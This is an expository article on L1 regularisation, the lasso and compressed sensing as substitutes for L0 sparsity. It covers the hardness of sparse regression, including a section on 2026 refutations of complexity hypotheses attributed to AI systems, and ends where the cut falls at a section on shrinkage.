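# L1 regularisation and compressed sensing as substitutes for L0 sparsity, and their use in interpretable models

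## Sparse models and the three ways of measuring size

L1 regularisation is a way of fitting a mathematical model to data so that many of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, come out as exactly zero. A model is sparse when few of its parameters are non-zero. Sparse models appeal to people who want to understand a model as well as use it, because a parameter of zero drops out and needs no explanation. The direct way to find one is to search for the model with the fewest non-zero parameters. This is called L0 minimisation, and it is computationally hard in general. L1 regularisation replaces the count of non-zero parameters with the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which a computer can minimise efficiently.

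Compressed sensing grew out of the same replacement of L0 with L1, in signal processing. The theory covers recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, and it gives conditions under which the L1 and L0 answers are the same. Statisticians have used L1 methods to choose variables, engineers to reconstruct images, and AI researchers to look for readable structure inside neural networks.

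### A linear model

Suppose an estate agent wants to predict the selling price of a house from its floor area, number of bedrooms and age. A linear model multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of £3,000 per square metre, £10,000 per bedroom and minus £500 per year of age, the predicted price of a twenty-year-old house of 100 square metres with three bedrooms is 300,000 + 30,000 − 10,000, or £320,000. Fitting the model means estimating the weights from houses whose prices the agent already knows.

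In matrix notation the model is

y = Ax.

A is a table with m rows, one for each house sold, and n columns, one for each attribute. The vector y lists the m prices, and x lists the n weights. The agent knows A and y and wants x. Row i of the equation y = Ax is yᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ. Real prices never fit such a formula exactly, so the agent uses regression to find an x that makes Ax close to y. The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared differences between the entries of Ax and y.

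The same equation describes different situations. In a medical scanner, x is the unknown image, each row of A describes one measurement, and y holds the readings. In audio or image processing, y is often the signal itself, the columns of A are building blocks for the signal, and x gives the amount of each block used. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, call such a collection of building blocks a dictionary. A Fourier dictionary contains pure tones, and a wavelet dictionary contains short localised bumps.

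### Counting entries and measuring length

The support of a vector is the set of positions at which it is non-zero. A vector is k-sparse if its support has at most k members. Take x = (3, 0, −4, 0). Its support is {1, 3}, so it is 2-sparse, and there are three common ways of saying how large it is:

| Measure | Definition | Value for (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 |
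| L1 | sum of the absolute values | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

L2 is ordinary straight-line length. L1 is the distance a taxi would drive on a grid of streets. L0 counts the nonzero entries and ignores their magnitudes, so an entry of 0.001 adds as much as an entry of 1,000.

L0 is not a norm, although it is often called the "L0 norm". A norm must scale with the vector, so doubling every entry must double the norm. Doubling the example to (6, 0, −8, 0) raises L1 to 14 and L2 to 10 but leaves L0 at 2. *Sparsity and High Dimensions* (De Castro and Gribonval, 2026) points out that L0 does satisfy another requirement, the triangle inequality, because the sum of two vectors never has more non-zero entries than the two vectors have in total.

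All three measures belong to a family defined by raising the absolute value of each entry to some power p and adding the results. For the example vector, p = 2 gives 25 (the square of the L2 norm), p = 1 gives 7, p = 1/2 gives about 3.73 and p = 0.1 gives about 2.26. As p shrinks towards zero, the contribution of each non-zero entry approaches 1, so the total approaches 2, the number of non-zero entries. Smaller values of p therefore measure sparsity more faithfully, but L1 is used because p = 1 is the smallest power for which the sum is convex.

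A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is convex, but an egg box, with its many separate dips, is not. An optimisation problem is convex if it seeks the lowest value of a convex function over a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its members. The solutions of y = Ax form such a set, since any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. In a convex problem, a point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest everywhere, so an algorithm that searches downhill cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.

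L0 is not convex, even for a single number. The count is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the line between those points has height 1/2 at the midpoint, below the count of 1 there. The difficulty comes from choosing which entries are zero. Boyd observes in the lecture slides *ℓ1-norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* that fixing those entries makes an otherwise convex problem convex again. Within the Lp family, the measure is convex only when p is at least 1. Tropp (2004) uses this fact in *Just Relax* to describe L1 as the convex function closest to L0.

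L1 and L2 are both convex, but squaring makes L2 penalise large numbers much more heavily. *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data* (Claerbout and Muir, 1973) gives the example of an expensive experiment that yields one number a day: 2.17, then 2.14, then 1638.03. The single number with the smallest sum of squared differences from these readings is the mean, about 547, which is close to none of them. The one with the smallest sum of absolute differences is the median, 2.17, which matches the first reading exactly and the second nearly, but leaves an enormous error on the third. Minimising L2 therefore favours many moderate numbers over one large one, while minimising L1 allows one large number if the rest can be zero or nearly so, which is the behaviour a search for sparse solutions needs.

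### More unknowns than equations

A system with as many independent equations as unknowns has exactly one solution x. When n exceeds m, for example when the agent has 50 sales and 200 attributes, the system is underdetermined. The null space of A then contains non-zero vectors v, for which Av = 0. If x solves the system, so does x + v, because A(x + v) = Ax + Av = y + 0 = y. The same is true for any multiple of v, so if the system has a solution, it has infinitely many.

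A small case shows what this means. Two otherwise identical houses each sell for £20,000 above the standard price. The first has a garage and a sea view, the second a garden and a sea view. What is each feature worth? With unknowns for garage, garden and view, in thousands of pounds, the equations are x₁ + x₃ = 20 and x₂ + x₃ = 20. Every vector of the form (t, t, 20 − t) satisfies both. Four of the candidates are:

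| Garage, garden, view | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 20) | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| (20, 20, 0) | 2 | 40 | 28.3 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 3 | 30 | 17.3 |
| (6.7, 6.7, 13.3) | 3 | 26.7 | 16.3 |

The last row has the smallest L2 norm of all the solutions, and it gives every feature a nonzero value. The first row has the smallest L0 and the smallest L1. In that row, the view is worth £20,000 and the other two features are worth nothing.

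Sparsity identifies a unique solution here because only one solution has a single non-zero entry. If there were two, their difference would lie in the null space and have at most two non-zero entries. But the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), which have three non-zero entries or none, so the two solutions must be the same. De Castro and Gribonval prove that, in general, every k-sparse vector is the only k-sparse solution of its own system exactly when every non-zero vector in the null space has more than 2k non-zero entries.

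The sparsest answer, that buyers pay for the view, could still be wrong. The two sales would look the same if garages and gardens were each worth £20,000 and views were worth nothing. Sparsity is an assumption about the world, and the person fitting the model has to defend it on grounds other than the fit.

L2 has a clear advantage in these problems because minimising it gives exactly one solution. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that this is true of any strictly convex measure, meaning one whose graph contains no straight stretches. The squared L2 norm is strictly convex, and when the rows of A are independent, the solution is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y. L1 is convex but not strictly convex, so several solutions can tie for the smallest norm. For the equation x₁ + x₂ = 1, the solutions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all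 have an L1 norm of 1. Minimising L1 therefore does not guarantee a sparse solution, or even a single one, unless A meets further conditions.

The drawback of minimising the L2 norm, as the last row of the table shows, is that the solution is usually not sparse. Chen and colleagues built a test signal from one element of a wavelet dictionary, but the representation with the smallest L2 norm used many elements. In *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Wakin (2008) tried to recover a sparse signal from only 60 of its Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly particular frequencies are present. The L1 solution reproduced the signal exactly, while the L2 solution was not even a reasonable approximation.

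### Sparse parameters and sparse codes

"Sparsity" can mean two different things, which are easy to confuse. In the house-price model, x holds the parameters, which the agent fits once and then uses for every house. If 195 of the 200 weights are zero, the whole model can be written down with just five weights, and nobody needs to ask about the other 195 attributes again.

With a dictionary, A is fixed, and each new signal y gets its own code x, which lists the few building blocks present in that signal. A dictionary of 10,000 elements could describe every signal with a code of 20 non-zero entries and still use all 10,000 elements over many signals. A person who wanted to understand the whole system would then have 10,000 elements to learn. The dictionary is often learned from examples, in which case its entries are parameters that need not be sparse.

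The same division applies to neural networks. Weight sparsity means few of the network's parameters are non-zero. Activation sparsity means few of its internal units are active on a given input. A network can have either without the other.

The evidence that sparse codes exist is strong for images and sound, since everyday file compression depends on them. The image format JPEG-2000 represents a picture using wavelets, and most of the coefficients are close to zero. Candès and Wakin took a million-pixel photograph, set all but the 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients to zero, and got back a picture that is hard to tell from the original. The discarded coefficients were small but not exactly zero, and Bruckstein and colleagues concede that real data seldom contain many strict zeros. A vector is usually called compressible if its entries fall off quickly in size, so that a few large ones nearly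 make up the whole. A practical theory has to cover such vectors as well as strictly sparse ones.

### Why statisticians wanted zeros

Tibshirani (1996), *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, is the standard reference for why sparse parameters are desirable. The lasso is least-squares regression with an L1 penalty. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the coefficients, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tibshirani gives two reasons for dissatisfaction with plain least squares.

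Shrinking some of the coefficients in a least-squares model, or setting them to zero, can improve its predictions. Least-squares estimates tend to be right on average but vary a good deal from one sample to the next, because they fit noise in the data along with the pattern. Either change introduces a small systematic error but reduces this variation, which can make predictions more accurate overall. Setting coefficients to zero also makes the model easier to interpret, because an analyst with many predictors would often like to find the smaller set with the strongest effects.

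Two methods were already established, subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps some predictors and drops the rest, which gives a readable model, but small changes in the data can produce a very different selection. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm, is stable but sets no coefficient to zero. Tibshirani offered the lasso to get both stability and zeros. The paper's main example uses eight clinical measurements to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso and subset selection kept the same three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. But when Tibshirani refitted the lasso model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the central 90% of the estimates for the prostate weight coefficient included zero, so its selection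 was uncertain.

Prediction and interpretation are separate aims. An analyst can test predictions against new data, but interpretation has no obvious test. According to the paper's summary, the lasso produces coefficients that are "exactly 0 and hence gives interpretable models". This conclusion depends on the assumption that people understand a model better when it has fewer terms, which is plausible for a model with three clinically named terms but much less obvious for one with thousands of unnamed terms.

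### From seismology to compressed sensing

The use of L1 to obtain sparse answers began in geophysics. Seismologists send vibrations into the ground and use the echoes to locate the boundaries between layers of rock. Claerbout and Muir complained in 1973 that the standard processing put a non-zero spike at every moment of the record, and hoped that the L1 norm might leave spikes only at real geological boundaries. According to Tropp's short history, Santosa and Symes proposed an L1 penalty for recovering such spike trains in 1986 and proved that it works under moderate restrictions. The idea reached statistics around 1990, in work by Donoho and Johnstone on removing noise, and the lasso followed. In a paper first published in 1998, Chen and colleagues gave the name basis pursuit to the version without noise, which takes the x with the smallest L1 norm among all those that satisfy y = Ax exactly.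 In June 2004, Candes, Romberg and Tao reported what they called a puzzling numerical experiment in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*. They took a standard test image for medical scanners and kept its Fourier coefficients along only 22 radial lines. Setting the missing coefficients to zero gave a picture full of artefacts. Choosing the image with the least total variation, a relative of the L1 norm that adds up the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels, recovered the original exactly. They also proved that L1 minimisation recovers a signal from randomly chosen frequencies with very high probability, provided the signal is sparse enough for the number of frequencies observed. That September, in *Compressed Sensing*, Donoho (2004) asked why anyone should acquire data that compression will throw away. He showed that a modest number of random-looking measurements, followed by basis pursuit,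 can do nearly as well as knowing in advance which coefficients matter. *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2006) gave similar guarantees for signals that are only compressible. The journal versions of all three papers came out in 2006, and the subject took its name from Donoho's title.

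## Why finding the fewest non-zero parameters is hard

The obvious way to minimise L0 is to try every possible support, and each trial takes little computation. For a target of k non-zero entries, *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) describes taking each set of k columns of A in turn and using Gaussian elimination to check whether some combination of them equals y. With noisy data, the procedure instead computes a least-squares fit on each set of k columns and selects the set with the smallest error.

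The search is hard because there are so many supports to try. An estate agent who wants the best model with exactly ten of 100 attributes has about 1.7 × 10¹³ supports to test. With 1,000 attributes, the number is about 2.6 × 10²³. At a million supports a second, a computer would need about 200 days for 100 attributes and more than 8 billion years for 1,000. Choosing eleven of the 1,000 attributes instead of ten would multiply the work by 90.

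### The count has no slope

Gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning, avoids this kind of search. It repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the objective, using the objective's slope to find that direction. But L0 counts non-zero parameters regardless of their magnitude, so it is flat everywhere except where a parameter is zero, where it jumps. If the objective is the squared error plus λ times L0, the penalty therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, and the algorithm moves towards the ordinary least-squares solution.

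Starting from a sparse vector doesn't help, because making a zero entry slightly non-zero adds the whole of λ to the objective but can lower the squared error only slightly. The best fit on any given support is therefore a local minimum. With n parameters there are 2ⁿ supports, so the objective can have exponentially many local minima.

A cleverer algorithm might still avoid both the search and the dips. The evidence against one comes from the theory of NP-hardness.

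### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an input of size n, an algorithm that takes n³ steps meets this definition, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. A computer can check one setting quickly, but v variables have 2ᵛ possible settings.

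A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time algorithm that converts every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. If exact cover reduces to sparse regression, for example, then a fast algorithm for sparse regression also gives a fast algorithm for exact cover. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

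Reductions chain together, so a proof of NP-hardness needs only one reduction from a problem already known to be NP-complete.

### The reduction from exact cover

In 1995 Natarajan proved that L0 minimisation is NP-hard by a reduction from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. A teacher wants to divide m pupils into groups of three and has a list of n trios who are willing to work together. Can the teacher pick trios from the list so that every pupil is in exactly one? This puzzle is NP-complete. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, give a version of the construction that turns it into a linear system:

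1. Give A one row for each element and one column for each set. Put a 1 in row i and column j if element i belongs to set j, and a 0 otherwise. Every column then contains exactly three ones.
2. Let y be a column of m ones.
3. Ask whether y = Ax has a solution with at most m/3 non-zero entries.

Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The system is:

| Element | {1,2,3} | {3,4,5} | {4,5,6} | Equation |
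|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ + x₃ = 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x₃ = 1 |

The solution x = (1, 0, 1) has 6/3 = 2 non-zero entries, which correspond to the sets {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. These sets form an exact cover.

The correspondence holds in both directions for any list of sets. An exact cover gives a solution with xⱼ = 1 for the sets in the cover and 0 for the rest. Each element belongs to exactly one set in the cover, so every entry of Ax is 1, and the cover has m/3 sets because each contains three elements. Conversely, if x solves the system with at most m/3 non-zero entries, every element must belong to at least one set whose entry in x is non-zero, since otherwise its equation would read 0 = 1. There are at most m/3 such sets, each with three elements, so they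 can include all m elements only if no two overlap, which makes them an exact cover.

The example is easy because its equations have only one solution, but longer lists can have many. With the list {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6}, {3,5,6} and {4,5,6}, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) solves the system and gives the same exact cover as before. But (½, ½, ½, ½, 0) is also a solution, because every element lies in exactly two of the first four sets. Without {4,5,6}, the only solution would be (½, ½, ½, ½), which has four non-zero entries, and no exact cover would exist.

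Minimising the L1 norm doesn't distinguish between these solutions. Every column contains three ones, so adding up all the equations gives 3(x₁ + … + xₙ) = m. Every solution without negative entries therefore has an L1 norm of m/3, the smallest possible, whether it describes a cover or a mixture of halves. If P ≠ NP, L1 minimisation must sometimes miss the sparsest solution, because it runs in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time method that always found the sparsest solution could be used to solve exact cover and every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

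Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Risk Ratio Comparison of l0 and l1 Penalized Regression*, compared the lasso with forward stepwise regression, which adds one variable at a time, on regression problems built from exact cover. The stepwise method always needed fewer sets than the lasso, so an exact solution to the L1 problem can be less sparse than an approximate solution to the L0 problem.

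The problem remains hard under small changes. Natarajan's theorem already allows Ax to differ from y by up to a fixed tolerance. For the penalised version, squared error plus λ times L0, Nguyen and colleagues found mistakes in earlier proofs, one of which used the power 1/p where p = 0. Their own proof uses the construction above and works for any λ between 0 and 3. With one set fewer than a cover needs, the penalty falls by λ, but at least three elements are left uncovered, which adds at least 3 to the squared error. The problem is still hard when the entries of x must be non-negative, because the solution that describes a cover contains only zeros and ones.

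### Approximate answers are hard too

In practice an analyst might accept a few more variables than necessary and a fit that is only close. Natarajan's theorem doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm with both kinds of slack. Foster and colleagues addressed that case. Their algorithm receives a matrix A of zeros and ones, a number k, and a guarantee that some k-sparse x satisfies y = Ax exactly, where y is all ones. It may return a vector with more than k non-zero entries, by a factor g, and with a squared error of up to h. They proved that for any positive constants δ, C₁ and C₂, no efficient algorithm can always succeed even with

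g = 2^((log n)^(1−δ)) and h = n^C₁ · m^(1−C₂).

The factor g grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. If n is about a million and δ is ½, the formula gives about 22, although the theorem describes growth and does not guarantee a value for any particular n. The theorem also allows a large error h. A vector of zeros has a squared error of m, because y consists of m ones. The allowed error is proportional to m raised to an exponent just below 1, multiplied by any fixed power of n, and the hard examples have enough rows to keep it below m. The theorem therefore covers algorithms that fit only modestly better than predicting zero every time. The same limits hold when random noise hides the exact values of y.

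Tolerating some error does little to make the problem easier, because repeating the equations magnifies any error. If we stack r copies of A on top of one another, and do the same with y, a vector that solves the original system still solves the stacked one. Any other vector has r times its original squared error, which exceeds the tolerance when r is large enough.

This theorem assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which means a running time such as n^(log n), where the exponent is a power of the logarithm of the input size. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because quasi-polynomial time is longer than polynomial time. Foster and colleagues also have a weaker theorem that can be proved assuming only P ≠ NP. It allows an excess factor of (1−δ) ln n and a squared error of m^(1−δ).

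For exact solutions, *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) gives a short argument, also assuming only P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a logarithmic factor of the sparsest solution. It uses set cover, in which the chosen sets may have any size and may overlap. For any α between 0 and 1, there are set cover instances for which it is NP-hard to tell whether an exact cover of k sets exists or every cover needs at least (1−α) ln m times as many. The support of any solution to y = Ax must be a cover, because an uncovered element would again give 0 = 1. An algorithm that always came within the logarithmic factor could therefore tell the two cases apart.

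### Beating brute force

NP-hardness is compatible with a wide range of running times. Trying every set of k non-zero parameters out of n takes roughly nᵏ steps, or 10³⁰ for ten parameters out of 1,000. An algorithm that took n^(k/2) steps would still not run in polynomial time when k grows with n, but it would need only 10¹⁵ steps in this example. Researchers in fine-grained complexity study exact exponents to determine whether such speedups are possible.

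Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2022) argued in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* that they are not. Their theorems differ in how they measure the error Ax − y and in what they assume. In each theorem, ε is any positive constant.

| Error measure and sparsity | Running time ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| L2, k at least 4 | n^(k−ε) | Min-Weight k-Clique hypothesis |
| L1 and other odd powers, k at least 2 | n^((1−ε)k) | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis |
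| L2, k = 2 | n^(2−ε) | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| L2, k at least 2 | n^((1−ε)k) | hardness of the closest vector problem |

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that if 3-SAT is generalised to allow longer conditions, the time needed for v variables approaches the 2ᵛ steps of exhaustive search as the permitted length grows. The closest vector problem is to find which point of a regular grid in many dimensions is nearest to a given target.

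A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. If every link has a weight, the Min-Weight k-Clique problem is to find the k-clique with the smallest total weight. The hypothesis was that no algorithm does substantially better than trying every set of k points. The reduction to regression gives A one column for each point and one row for each pair. For a link of weight w, the row has 2√w in the columns of its two endpoints, and the matching entry of y is √w. If x contains only zeros and ones, this row adds w to the squared error when x selects at most one endpoint, and 9w when x selects both, because Ax then overshoots the target by 3√w. The total error is therefore a constant plus eight times the weight of the selected clique, so the best k-sparse fit selects the lightest clique. Further rows with very large entries force exactly k entries of x to be close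 to 1, and rows for unlinked pairs make the error too large for any selection that isn't a clique.

### The refutations of October 2026

AI systems disproved both the SETH assumption and the clique assumption in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and its versions with longer conditions, in about 2^(O(v log log v / √log v)) steps. The exponent is v multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as v grows. This disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which the exponent for 3-SAT must stay above some fixed fraction of v. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic published its own refutation. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted a self-contained 18-page proof.

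Anthropic's model Claude discovered a different algorithm that refutes the clique hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, explain that it computes selected entries of a product of two long, thin matrices faster than any earlier algorithm. Known reductions turn this into faster algorithms for many other problems, including Min-Weight k-Clique when the weights are no larger than a fixed power of n. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan used weights of that size, so their clique-based theorem has lost its support, as have the theorems based on SETH.

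Their k = 2 bound needs only the assumption that the orthogonal vectors problem takes roughly quadratic time. This problem asks whether two lists of zero-one vectors contain a pair with no 1 in the same position. SETH and the clique hypothesis each implied the assumption, but both have been refuted, so neither is now a reason to believe it. The assumption may still be true, in which case the bound holds. The theorem based on the closest vector problem assumes neither hypothesis.

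None of this provides a faster algorithm for sparse regression. The reductions in the table show that fast regression would imply fast clique-finding or fast satisfiability, but a fast algorithm for either of those does not imply fast regression. Similarly, Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences people drew from ETH and SETH may still be true. However, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which refutes a related assumption, describes the loss of such lower bounds as a reason to hope again for faster algorithms.

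Natarajan's theorem is unaffected because his reduction relies on no unproved assumptions, and the conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists depends only on P ≠ NP. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the best known algorithms for 3-SAT still take more than polynomial time and that P versus NP remains open.

The quasi-polynomial assumption of Foster, Karloff and Thaler also stands. It is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than ETH for randomised algorithms, so the failure of ETH does not refute it. Refuting it would require reducing the exponent for 3-SAT from nearly v to a power of log v. Fortnow points out that the new method falls far short even of an easier target that would speed up all of NP, and gives nothing new for well-known problems such as the travelling salesman. Translating those problems into 3-SAT introduces too many extra variables.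 In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch proposes replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^c) steps. If that also holds for randomised algorithms, the quasi-polynomial assumption follows.

The new satisfiability algorithm also currently has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the algorithm's published settings to work out when it begins to differ from exhaustive search. The version with the best running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. The savings from the matrix algorithm are small as well. For 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, it lowers the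 exponent from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%, before counting overhead.

### What the worst case leaves open

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the sparsest solution for every A and y. The problem can still be easy for particular matrices, and exact solvers often solve problems of moderate size. If the columns of A are orthogonal and of equal length, the least-squares value of each entry doesn't depend on the others, so the best k-sparse fit comes from computing all n values and keeping the k largest in absolute value. This takes a few seconds for 1,000 attributes, even though there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible supports when k is 10.

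The columns cannot all be orthogonal when n exceeds m, because m-dimensional space has only m mutually orthogonal directions. Weaker conditions can be enough. Tillmann notes that efficient methods such as basis pursuit solve the L0 problem for suitable dictionaries and sufficiently sparse solutions. An engineer designing a scanner has some freedom to choose measurements that meet such conditions. The estate agent has less freedom, because large houses tend to have more bedrooms, so the columns for floor area and bedrooms will be correlated however many sales the agent records.

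## How an L1 penalty sets parameters to zero

Basis pursuit and the lasso both replace the count of non-zero entries with the L1 norm. If ‖x‖₁ stands for the L1 norm of x and ‖x‖₂ for its L2 norm, basis pursuit is the problem

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to Ax = y,

and the lasso is the problem

minimise ½‖y − Ax‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁.

Increasing λ gives a solution with a smaller L1 norm but a larger error. The factor of ½ is there only to simplify the algebra. Without it, λ must be twice as large to give the same solution.

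A large enough λ makes every entry of the lasso solution zero. As λ falls towards zero the error disappears, and Chen, Donoho and Saunders point out that the solution then behaves like that of basis pursuit. Tibshirani originally wrote the lasso in a third way, minimising the squared error subject to ‖x‖₁ ≤ t for some budget t. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, explain that the budget and the penalty are interchangeable: every t has a λ that gives the same solution, and the reverse, although the matching pairs depend on the data. (This is Ryan Tibshirani; Robert Tibshirani proposed the lasso.)

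The L0 versions are not interchangeable. Suppose the best models with zero, one and two non-zero entries have errors of 10, 9 and 0. With a penalty of λ per non-zero entry, their totals are 10, 9 + λ and 2λ. The one-entry model beats the empty model only if λ is below 1, and beats the two-entry model only if λ is above 9, so no value of λ selects it.

### The largest convex function below the count

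Boyd makes precise the idea that L1 is the convex function closest to L0. Over vectors whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, the L1 norm is the convex envelope of the number of non-zero entries, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds that number.

To prove this for a single entry x, let f be any convex function that stays at or below the count for x from −1 to 1. Then f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1. Convexity keeps f at or below the straight line from (0, f(0)) to (1, f(1)), so f(x) ≤ x for x from 0 to 1. The same argument on the negative side gives f(x) ≤ |x| on the whole interval. Since |x| is itself convex and never exceeds the count there, it is the largest such function.

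Any longer vector x in the box is the average of a random vector whose i-th entry is the sign of xᵢ (1 or −1) with probability |xᵢ| and 0 otherwise. This random vector has ‖x‖₁ non-zero entries on average. Since f is convex, f(x) is at most the average value of f at the random vector. And since f never exceeds the number of non-zero entries, f(x) ≤ ‖x‖₁ again.

The box is needed because a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising, and without a bound on the entries it would eventually exceed n, the largest possible count. The only convex functions that stay at or below the count everywhere are constants no greater than zero, which are useless as substitutes. If entries have absolute value at most R, the envelope is ‖x‖₁/R, so an entry of size R/2 counts as half a non-zero entry. Because the envelope never exceeds the count, the smallest L1 norm among the solutions, divided by R, is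 a lower bound on the number of non-zero entries in any solution in the box.

### Corners

The L1 solution contains exact zeros because of the shape of the norm, not because the norm is the best convex approximation to L0. With two unknowns, the points whose L1 norm is at most t form a diamond with corners at (t, 0), (0, t), (−t, 0) and (0, −t), where one entry is zero. The points whose L2 norm is at most t form a disc, which has no corners.

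The solutions of the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 form a line. If a small diamond centred at the origin grows until it touches this line, the point of contact is the solution with the smallest L1 norm. Here that point is the corner (0, 1), where the norm is 1. A growing disc touches the line at (0.4, 0.8), where neither entry is zero. The disc first touches a line on an axis only if the line is parallel to the other axis, whereas the diamond first touches at a corner for every slope except the two that match its sides. For those slopes it touches along a whole side, which is the tie seen earlier for x₁ + x₂ = 1.

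In three dimensions the diamond becomes an octahedron. Each of its six corners has one non-zero entry, points inside its edges have two, and points inside its faces have three. Chen and colleagues note that, in any number of dimensions, basis pursuit has a solution with no more non-zero entries than there are independent equations. An estate agent with 50 sales and 200 attributes can therefore always find an L1 solution with at most 50 non-zero weights. Whether it is the sparsest solution depends on further conditions on A.

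The lasso can be pictured similarly. The x with the smallest squared error lies at the centre of a set of ellipses, each joining points of equal error. Tibshirani describes the solution as the first point where the growing ellipses touch the diamond. This point is sometimes at a corner and sometimes partway along a side, so the lasso produces some zeros without making every solution as sparse as possible.

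### Soft thresholding

The case of one parameter shows exactly when a zero appears. Let z be the value that fits the data best without a penalty. The lasso chooses the x that minimises

½(z − x)² + λ|x|.

If the minimum is at a positive x, the slope x − z + λ must be zero there, so x = z − λ, which is positive only if z is greater than λ. If the minimum is at a negative x, the same reasoning gives x = z + λ, which is negative only if z is less than −λ. For z from −λ to λ, neither case applies, so the minimum is at x = 0. This rule, which moves z towards zero by λ and stops if it reaches zero, is called soft thresholding.

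An L1 penalty can set a parameter x to exactly zero because its pull towards zero does not weaken as x gets small. The slope of λ|x| is λ for all positive x, while the slope of the L2 penalty λx² is 2λx, which shrinks to zero as x does. Suppose the error term is ½(x − z)², with z = 0.4 and λ = 1. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the error term by 0.035, from 0.08 to 0.045. The L1 penalty adds 0.1, which outweighs that reduction, so x stays at zero. The L2 penalty adds only 0.01, so x moves. The minimum with the L2 penalty is at z/(1 + 2λ), or about 0.13, and is zero only when z is zero.

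An L0 penalty of λ for a non-zero entry leads to hard thresholding, which keeps z unchanged if |z| exceeds √(2λ) and otherwise replaces it with zero. When the columns of A are orthogonal and have length 1, each of the three penalties acts on the entries separately, with z = Aᵀy. For z = (3, 1.2, 0.4), the results are:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Soft thresholding (L1), threshold 1 | (2, 0.2, 0) |
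| Hard thresholding (L0), threshold 1 | (3, 1.2, 0) |
| Squared L2 penalty, λ = 1 | (1, 0.4, 0.13) |

Soft and hard thresholding select the same two entries here, but they treat values near the threshold differently. If new data moved an entry of z from 0.99 to 1.01, the output of hard thresholding would jump from 0 to 1.01, while the output of soft thresholding would rise only to 0.01. The continuity of soft thresholding is one source of the stability that Tibshirani wanted.

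Tibshirani also interprets the lasso solution as the most probable x given the data, if the analyst assumes beforehand that each coefficient comes from a double-exponential distribution. This distribution puts more weight near zero and on very large values than the normal distribution that corresponds to ridge regression.

### Shrinkage and refitting

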